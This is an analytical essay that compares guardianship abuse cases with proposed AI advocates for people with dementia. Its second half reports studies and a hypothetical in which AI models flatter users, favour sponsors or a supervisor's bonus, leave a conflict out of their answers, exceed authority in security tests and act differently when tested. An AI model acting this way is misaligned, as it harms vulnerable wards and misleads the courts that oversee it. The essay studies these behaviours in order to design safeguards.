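Judges need guardians, especially for wards few people want to take on. After discussing the conflict in Chorost's case, Mayersohn appointed Murphy to 11 more guardianships. When another examiner later criticized Murphy, her lawyer warned that sanctions would discourage others from serving. A judge who believes this has a reason to be lenient even with guardians who aren't friends.

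In Ventura the ties were also personal. Esquibias told the court that colleagues who attended his wedding had celebrated the couple's relationship "in this very courtroom", and a retired judge had signed the marriage license. Robert Baskin's law firm represented at least two of the clients who paid Townsgate. His family trust had lent Friend $1 million in 2018, and he later represented her in a dispute over the company. Baskin saw no conflict in hiring Townsgate if the court approved it, and he said he had lent money to many people. CalMatters found no record of any client's lawyer objecting to the arrangement.

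None of this proves that anyone did Friend a favour. Repeated contact can also help wards, because a judge learns which guardians are careful. But a ward's lawyer is less useful if repeated contact has left that lawyer with closer ties to the guardian than to the client.

Lund left probate court in autumn 2025, weeks after CalMatters sent officials questions about the payments. In March 2026 his successor, Gilbert Romero, ruled that Friend had broken court rules in three cases by hiring her husband, according to CalMatters (2026). Romero blocked Esquibias's fees in those cases and ordered Friend to stop using Townsgate. He also suspended her as trustee of a family trust that had paid the company $1.1 million.

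In the trust case, Romero's court presumed that the payments breached Friend's duty, so she has to show that they were fair (*In re the Mettler Revocable Living Trust Dated June 14 2004*, Ventura County Superior Court, 2026). This raises the chance of punishment without requiring better detection. Friend objects that it is unfair to apply a new view to arrangements the court had already approved. She has a point, though the rules against such conflicts were not new.

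### The cases side by side

| Case | Could the decision-maker profit? | Who objected? | Did the court know? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April Parks, Nevada | Yes, through hourly fees | Relatives | It approved her filings, some of them false |
| Fierle's do-not-resuscitate orders, Florida | No proven link | A ward, his doctors, his daughter and a friend | Only days before he died |
| Britney Spears, California | Yes, through a share of her earnings | The ward | Yes |
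| Luzerne County, Pennsylvania | Yes, through secret payments | Some parents and officials | The judges were the ones taking money |
| Friend, Ventura County | Yes, through her husband's businesses | Relatives | In many instances |
| Murphy, New York | Yes, through her own company | Relatives and a court examiner | Yes |
| Oveross, Los Angeles (alleged) | Yes, through hidden checks | A client and a client's nephew | No |
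| Public guardianship office, Colorado | Hardly | A hospital and former staff | Unclear |

The decision-maker could clearly profit in six of the eight cases. In several of them the court also knew about the conflict or the ward's objection, so the court's ignorance can't fully explain the abuse. In all eight, nobody with the power to stop the decision-maker did so for a long time. The cases share this feature partly because abuse that is stopped quickly rarely becomes a case.

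### Bad people, poor screening or too little money?

Character surely matters, since many guardians face the same temptations and don't steal, but it doesn't fully explain the abuse. Murphy operated in both counties, and her company's payments stopped only where a judge asked for more disclosure. Character also can't explain why Lund approved payments that Romero later questioned.

Screening might have kept some of them out, but most had no obvious record when they started. California had licensed Friend, Bogdanovich and Oveross. Warnings came later, and the authorities did little about them. In 2017 an appeals court ordered Friend's removal as administrator of an estate because she had shown bias. The licensing bureau fined her $750 in 2020 for "dishonesty and unprofessional conduct" after she failed to report leaving that case. It kept renewing her license, and in June 2025 Lund appointed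 her conservator for a woman with more than $3 million. Checking a guardian's record before each new appointment would probably help more than stricter initial screening.

Lack of money is the best rival explanation. Colorado's legislature expected its public guardianship office to raise $1.7 million in donations, but the office collected about $2,000 in two years. New York City has just over a dozen judges for 17,411 people under guardianship, or more than 1,000 each. Nina Kohn, a law professor, told ProPublica that "the easiest way to reduce the workload is not to look for problems."

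Poor funding also makes bad guardians harder to replace. Nebraska created its public guardian's office after a private guardian with more than 600 wards stole from them. The office initially turned down 77 percent of appointments in 2020, according to Flatwater Free Press, and nearly all appointments in the year before Stamp's arrest.

A court needs no extra money to refuse a payment that it already knows breaks its rules. Colorado's guardianship office also had problems besides money. Seven of its 11 guardians left within weeks of its 2024 year-end report, and most of those who left over the years blamed a toxic workplace. The director resigned in 2025, and a partner organization says the office has improved a lot under her successor.

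### Cases chosen because they went wrong

The main weakness of this comparison is that all these cases are known because something went badly wrong. Somebody objected in every case in the table, but this doesn't mean that captured guardians usually face objections, because journalists and prosecutors seldom hear about a case in which nobody objects. The table also can't show how often a judge ends a conflict by raising it privately before any money changes hands.

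Comparing how different judges treated the same guardian helps somewhat because the guardian's character stays the same, but other things may change along with the judge. Romero had recently approved some of the fees and costs himself, and he moved to reconsider them nearly three weeks after CalMatters published its story, so publicity may have mattered as much as the change of judge.

A proper test of these conditions would start with guardianship files chosen at random. One group of reviewers would record whether the guardian could profit, whether the ward could complain and how closely the court supervised the guardian. Another group, who had not seen those records, would visit the wards and judge whether the guardian's decisions had served them. If guardians who could hire their own companies bought no more care than other guardians did for similar wards, the case for blaming profit would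 be much weaker.

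## Which lessons apply to AI advocates?

Nobody seems to have appointed an AI as a guardian yet. Most proposals for AI advocates come from medical ethics, where the usual problem is a patient who can no longer say whether she wants a treatment.

### Who has proposed them

When a patient loses capacity, a relative often has to guess what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites a review in which these guesses about end-of-life care were wrong in a third or more of cases. In 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical tool to help. It would survey many people and use the answers of those similar to the patient, such as a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer, to predict what she would want. A later proposal, the "personalized patient preference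 predictor", would use the patient's own messages and other writings, perhaps by training a language model on them.

Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether a similar tool could help children. They discuss a real case in which a girl of about 12 refused a heart transplant, later changed her mind, and said at 18 that she was glad. A tool that predicted this might have given her doctors a reason to press her. But a treatment can create the preference that seems to justify it, since someone may come to value a transplant because she has lived with one. They conclude that such predictions could inform a judgment about the child's best interests but can't count as her own decision.

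*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, considers patients who appoint a chatbot to make their medical decisions. In the user study *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), participants liked AI proxies as a safe place to think through hard choices, with a human proxy still making the decision.

Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, propose "AI Voice", in which an AI presents the interests of future people, animals and nature at a meeting. They distinguish a right to voice from a right to decide. An AI with only a right to voice could warn a planning committee about damage to a wetland, while one with both rights could also vote. Their existing example is much more modest. In a London exhibition held by the conservation charity WWF, an AI narrated possible futures for the UK's environment.

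Ars Technica reported that no hospital had deployed an "AI surrogate", though one researcher was starting to work towards a pilot. Courts have instead started to use AI to check on guardians. Nevada's monitoring portal uses it to look for signs of fraud, according to NCSC's *Strengthening guardianship monitoring with AI*. Elsewhere, it screens guardians' yearly reports for lateness and possible errors, according to *Trends in State Courts 2025* (2025).

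*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) objects to personalized predictors of what patients want. If a patient once wrote to her sister that she never wanted a feeding tube, her doctors can read the message and don't need a prediction. If she wrote nothing relevant, the AI will still produce a plausible answer, but at best it will reflect what people like her tend to want. I think this is mostly right, although it underestimates how hard it is to find one message among 20,000. An AI could find and quote the message, and a judge could check the quote much more easily than a prediction.

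Steven Stryker's case suggests another limit to predicting a person's wishes. His doctors, daughter and friend all knew that he wanted to live, and Rebecca Fierle had already heard this, so she would have learned nothing new from even a perfect prediction.

### Whose ratings train the advocate?

Developers usually train a language model in at least three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns from example questions with good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

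A ward with advanced dementia can't compare two letters about her care, so someone else would have to rate them, such as care home staff, a relative, the guardian or a contractor who has never met her. Each of these raters might prefer a letter for reasons that have nothing to do with her, as a manager might if one letter creates less work.

Even a mild preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose staff compare a letter that agrees with the care home and one that questions it, and prefer the agreeable letter 60 percent of the time. A common method gives each letter a score and sets the gap between the scores to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Although this gap is small, a model that simply maximizes the score would write the agreeable letter every time. Developers limit how far this training can change a model, so the real share would be somewhere between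 60 and 100 percent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mechanism, in which raters' habits become a rule that agreement is good.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to its GPT-4o model, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes a test of 11 models, which affirmed whichever side the user took in 48 percent of moral conflicts.

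When an AI assistant affects a ward, its user would often be someone else. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) uses the term "non-user" for someone who is affected by an assistant but doesn't operate it. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants described conflicts with another person to an AI. They trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again, yet its answers mentioned the other person less. A care home manager who complains to an AI about a difficult resident could be in the same position as these participants, and would probably rate the AI highly.

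There is also good evidence that the ratings are not solely to blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These were small models, so the largest commercial ones may differ. One of them became 13.9 points more likely to echo users' opinions between fine-tuning and its final version, so the later stages can still matter.

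If Yang and colleagues are right, an AI advocate could learn from its example answers to please the wrong people, before anyone rates its responses. A developer might naturally use real guardianship files as examples because judges have approved them, but that could let in filings like April Parks's, which judges also approved.

Better raters would still help. Independent visitors who have met the ward could compare letters without knowing who pays for the AI. People in the early stages of dementia could judge how the AI handles invented cases, though they may want something different a few years later.

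### Who profits from the AI's decisions?

An AI has no use for a ward's savings, but the company that builds it (the provider) and the organization that sets it up for a particular job (the deployer) can profit from its decisions. The deployer normally controls the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user may never see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a ranking in which a model obeys the platform first, then the developer who builds on it, then the user. A deployer could therefore give secret instructions that conflict with what the user wants. The ranking doesn't include a ward who gives no instructions.

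Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as travel assistants, with a system prompt in which the deployer gently suggested prioritizing certain sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate varied widely between models, and was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

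A user can defend herself against sponsored recommendations with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models and found an average sponsored recommendation rate of 46.9 percent. The rate fell to 1.0 percent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. A woman with advanced dementia can't make that request. Someone else could put it in the AI's standing instructions, but the person who writes them may profit from the sponsored recommendations.

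In these experiments the deployer told the models whom to favour. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model would favour its supervisor without being told to. Eight models advised an invented company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. Their instructions were to be objective, and a document mentioned that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. Each model gave advice many times, reporting sometimes to the chief executive and sometimes to the board or an outside auditor.

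When the models reported to the chief executive, they recommended cuts that were 8.1 percentage points deeper if the company was about to miss the target than if it was about to reach it. When they reported to the auditor, the difference was 4.3 points. The 3.8-point gap is only weak evidence that the reporting line had an effect (p = 0.065, one-sided). In a follow-up with four models that reported to the chief executive, the difference was 12.2 points if he received the bonus and 4.2 if a colleague did, which is stronger evidence. So and Imas deliberately included models they expected to respond, and the models are older than today's best. Three of the eight showed no significant effect.

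The most useful findings for guardianship come from the attempts to fix the problem. Asking the models to consider all stakeholders made almost no difference, and asking them to identify conflicts of interest had an uncertain effect. Telling them that this particular bonus was a conflict and must not influence the advice reduced the bonus's effect by 81 percent. Someone who sets up an AI advocate should therefore name the specific conflict. They can only do that if they know about it, and judges did not know that AdventHealth was paying Fierle.

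An AI advocate may also have to criticize its provider, for example if a faulty update has led to missed payments. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories on seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own companies' controversies more favourably than other models did. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no evidence of this. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism. Nobody would notice a bias this small in a single conversation, just as nobody could see from one file that Parks was charging ward after ward for Christmas deliveries.

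Sellers can also influence an AI that doesn't work for them. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol shopped on a simulated website at a low reasoning setting. It picked the best product every time before the site added sponsored listings, but only 63.3 percent of the time afterward. An AI choosing a care home from an online directory could likewise pick a worse home because of sponsored listings, even if nobody had tampered with the AI.

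AI systems don't necessarily side with business. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue, and that showing alternatives looks like bad salesmanship but is good for buyers. Merchants who want an AI to sell things should use a separate one and disclose its purpose. By the same reasoning, a care home may use an AI to sell its services, but that AI shouldn't be the resident's advocate.

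Disclosure is a weaker solution. OpenAI and Microsoft say that sponsored content should not influence their assistants' ordinary answers, but *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that users can miss a sponsored recommendation even when the chatbot discloses it. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a conversational AI currently owes its user no fiduciary duty, so the law may demand less of it than of any guardian in this history.

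The provider can also change an AI advocate after the court has approved it. Replacing a human guardian takes a court order, but a provider could replace every ward's AI advocate overnight with an update. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that developers review major changes, document the reasons for them and keep a record that regulators can examine. It leaves open what to do if a third party gains control over the changes. A chain of care homes might have that sort of influence if it is the provider's biggest customer.

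### What would a court be able to see?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. These agents were supposed to hack other targets, so we can't infer how often an AI that pays bills would exceed its authority. But the incidents are a good reason to limit what an AI advocate is able to do, rather than rely on its instructions alone. For example, the bank could refuse unusual transfers.

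A judge could try to supervise an AI by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. So and Imas give an example in which a model's reasoning and answer differed. In its reasoning, the model calculated that ending a research program would earn the chief executive his bonus, and wrote that the bonus should not be the main reason for ending it. It then recommended ending the program because of "high execution risk" and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas warn that this doesn't prove concealment, since the recommendation was meant to be short, but a judge who saw only the recommendation would still have missed the conflict. The written reasoning is also incomplete, so finding no sign of the payer's influence in it is only weak evidence that there was none.

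Outside audits could help. The Associated Press reported that six US technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who examines a company's safety procedures might not notice that its AI buys too many extras for people with dementia. Somebody would have to test for that specifically, and a court would have to act on the result. A court may not act even when it knows about a problem. The judge in Ventura County knew about Angelique Friend's conflict of interest for years and kept approving the payments.

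### Where the comparison with guardians fails

An AI is easier to examine than a human guardian. A court can log everything the AI reads and does, and test it on a thousand fictional wards before appointing it to a real one. The court can also replay a decision with one fact changed, such as the name of the payer, which is impossible with a human guardian. An AI also lacks personal reasons to exploit a ward, such as gambling debts, a spouse's home care company or the hope of an inheritance.

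Tests can miss an advocate's bias, however. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the airline experiment, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7 percent, although the original results implied about 65 percent for one comparable model. The AI that judged the answers had used up its word limit on reasoning before it gave a verdict. A court that relied on such a test would have certified a biased advocate. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to change its behaviour when it detects a particular context, and a model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

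The biggest disadvantage of an AI advocate is that one flaw could affect every ward at once. Suppose 10,000 wards have 500 human guardians with 20 wards each. If 5 percent of the guardians are captured, about 500 wards suffer. Now suppose a single AI system serves all 10,000 wards and has a 5 percent chance of being captured. The expected number of victims is still 500, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

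A shared flaw is also harder to notice. An auditor can spot a guardian who buys too much home care by comparing their spending with other guardians'. If every ward in the state has the same AI advocate, the overspending becomes the average. Keeping some wards with human guardians or using AI systems from several providers would help, though systems trained in similar ways may share the same flaws.

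### The case that AI would reduce abuse

An AI advocate should be compared with the guardians people actually get. Some of them, like Colorado's public guardians, had too many clients and weren't expected to visit them. Much of the harm in this history came from neglect, and an AI doesn't run out of time in the same way. It could read every accounting the day it arrived, call a ward every morning, and apply for a benefit that an overworked guardian would have forgotten.

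*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends AI predictions of patients' preferences partly because relatives who act as surrogates often guess wrong too, and find the responsibility very stressful. An AI could be wrong quite often and still do better than relatives.

These are strong arguments for trying AI, especially for monitoring. An AI that reads guardians' reports and flags the odd ones can help even if it is biased, because a person checks what it flags and the guardian can respond. It could have compared Parks's 50 to 100 files in minutes. But the National Center for State Courts lists the Nevada project as in progress and reports no results for thefts caught or false alarms. If court staff came to trust the AI and stopped reading the files it didn't flag, guardians could learn what it misses.

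The argument is weaker for an AI that makes decisions. Such an AI can call a ward every morning, but a ward with advanced dementia may not answer, and the AI won't see that tape is holding her shoes together. A cheap AI might also give the state an excuse not to hire people who would see this.

### Six safeguards

The human cases suggest six safeguards that a court could adapt for AI advocates. The table describes the AI version of each, and the last column rates how well the evidence supports the human version.

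| Safeguard | Version for an AI advocate | Human evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate payer | A court or public fund pays, and the care provider can neither instruct the AI nor cancel it | Suggestive cases only |
| Independent lawyer | A human lawyer can read the logs and ask the court to suspend the AI | Moderate |
| Central register with unique identifiers | One number for each combination of model version, instructions and payer, linked to every ward it serves | Weak |
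| Live accounts | The court sees each payment as it happens and has to approve unusual ones | Weak for watching, moderate for blocking |
| Unannounced visits | A person visits the ward, and auditors slip invented cases into the AI's ordinary work | Weak |
| Expiring appointment | The appointment ends after a year or a major update unless the court renews it | Very weak |

The evidence for a separate payer comes mostly from cases in which a guardian profited from a company or hospital. No study has compared similar wards whose guardians had different payers. Public funding doesn't guarantee good service, as Colorado found. For an AI, control over its instructions probably matters more than control over payment, so the court would have to take both away from the care provider.

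The evidence for lawyers is the strongest of the six. In a randomized experiment, trained lawyers got some children out of foster care sooner, and people in Maine who had lawyers were less likely to end up under full guardianship. But these studies measured outcomes, which are a poor guide to a lawyer's loyalty. An AI's ward should have a human lawyer, because a second AI built on the same model might share the first one's flaws and agree with it because of them.

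A register of AI advocates would let a court find every ward that a faulty version had served. Without a register of guardians, Nebraska judges dealt with Becky Stamp's wards county by county. *Guardianship & Technology* (State Justice Institute, 2025) reports that the National Center for State Courts and two partner organizations have already written data standards for guardianship records. An AI's identifying number could go in the same files. But no study shows that registers reduce abuse. California keeps a list of licensed fiduciaries, and CalMatters found that the bureau that runs it hadn't fulfilled its promise to protect people.

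Monitoring bank accounts in real time is too new for there to be evidence of how well it works. There is better evidence for blocking withdrawals. Average losses in Japan fell after courts began to restrict access to wards' savings, although other changes may explain part of the fall. Blocking is easy with an AI because the bank's computer can refuse any payment that is not on a court-approved list.

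Visits have obvious advantages but little measured effect. Texas inspected troubled facilities every week without warning, but independent monitors found violations soon after the visits became less frequent. The invented cases are a good addition for an AI because they must look real, which makes it harder for the AI to behave better only when someone is testing it.

The argument for expiry dates rests on a few cases and common sense. Jenny Hatch's guardianship ended on schedule, but the Norths' temporary order became permanent. Renewal would be more meaningful for an AI than for a person, because the court could rerun the original tests on the current version and see what had changed.

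### An AI paid by the care home

Mrs. Ames, an invented example, is 88, has advanced dementia and lives in a care home with 79 other residents. She receives $3,000 a month in benefits. An AI manages her money, pays the home's basic charge of $2,600 and spends the remaining $400 on clothes, the dentist and anything else she needs. The home pays $20,000 a year for the AI, which serves all 80 residents, and staff rate its messages from one to five stars.

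The home starts offering a "companionship package" for $250 a month. The AI approves it for Mrs. Ames and 59 other residents, so the home takes in an extra $180,000 a year. Nobody told the AI to favour the home. Staff gave its messages five stars when it approved requests quickly and two stars when it asked questions, and the provider used the ratings to improve its product. The provider also knows that the home can cancel the contract. Mrs. Ames can't complain, and the court sees invoices that match the payments.

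A court could test for this before the appointment by giving the AI 200 invented residents' files twice and changing only the payer. Suppose the AI approves the package for 120 residents when the home pays and for 80 when the court pays, while independent reviewers who don't know the payer think 50 would benefit. The AI approves 70 packages too many when the home pays, and changing the payer removes only 40 of them. The other 30 probably come from its training, perhaps from those star ratings, so they would remain even if a public fund paid, and a test that only compared the two payers would miss them.

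The court should also check whether the AI will act against the home. Some of the invented files could describe a resident who has lost 15 pounds in two months while the home bills for help with meals. An advocate should report this to the home's regulator. An AI that only asks the manager about it is serving whoever pays for it, even if it wastes no money.

If the AI passes, the court could charge every care home in the state the same fee per resident and pay the AI's provider directly. The homes would still bear the cost, but none could save money by cancelling an AI that complained. The bank would pay Mrs. Ames's regular charge automatically and hold any new monthly charge until a court official approved it. Her lawyer would receive a list of everything the AI had bought from the home. If the package was a mistake, the register would identify the other 59 residents and people in other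 homes that used the same version.

The log can show that the AI approved two hours of companionship every Tuesday, but not whether anybody came. A visitor would have to go on a Tuesday afternoon to check whether someone is sitting with Mrs. Ames.
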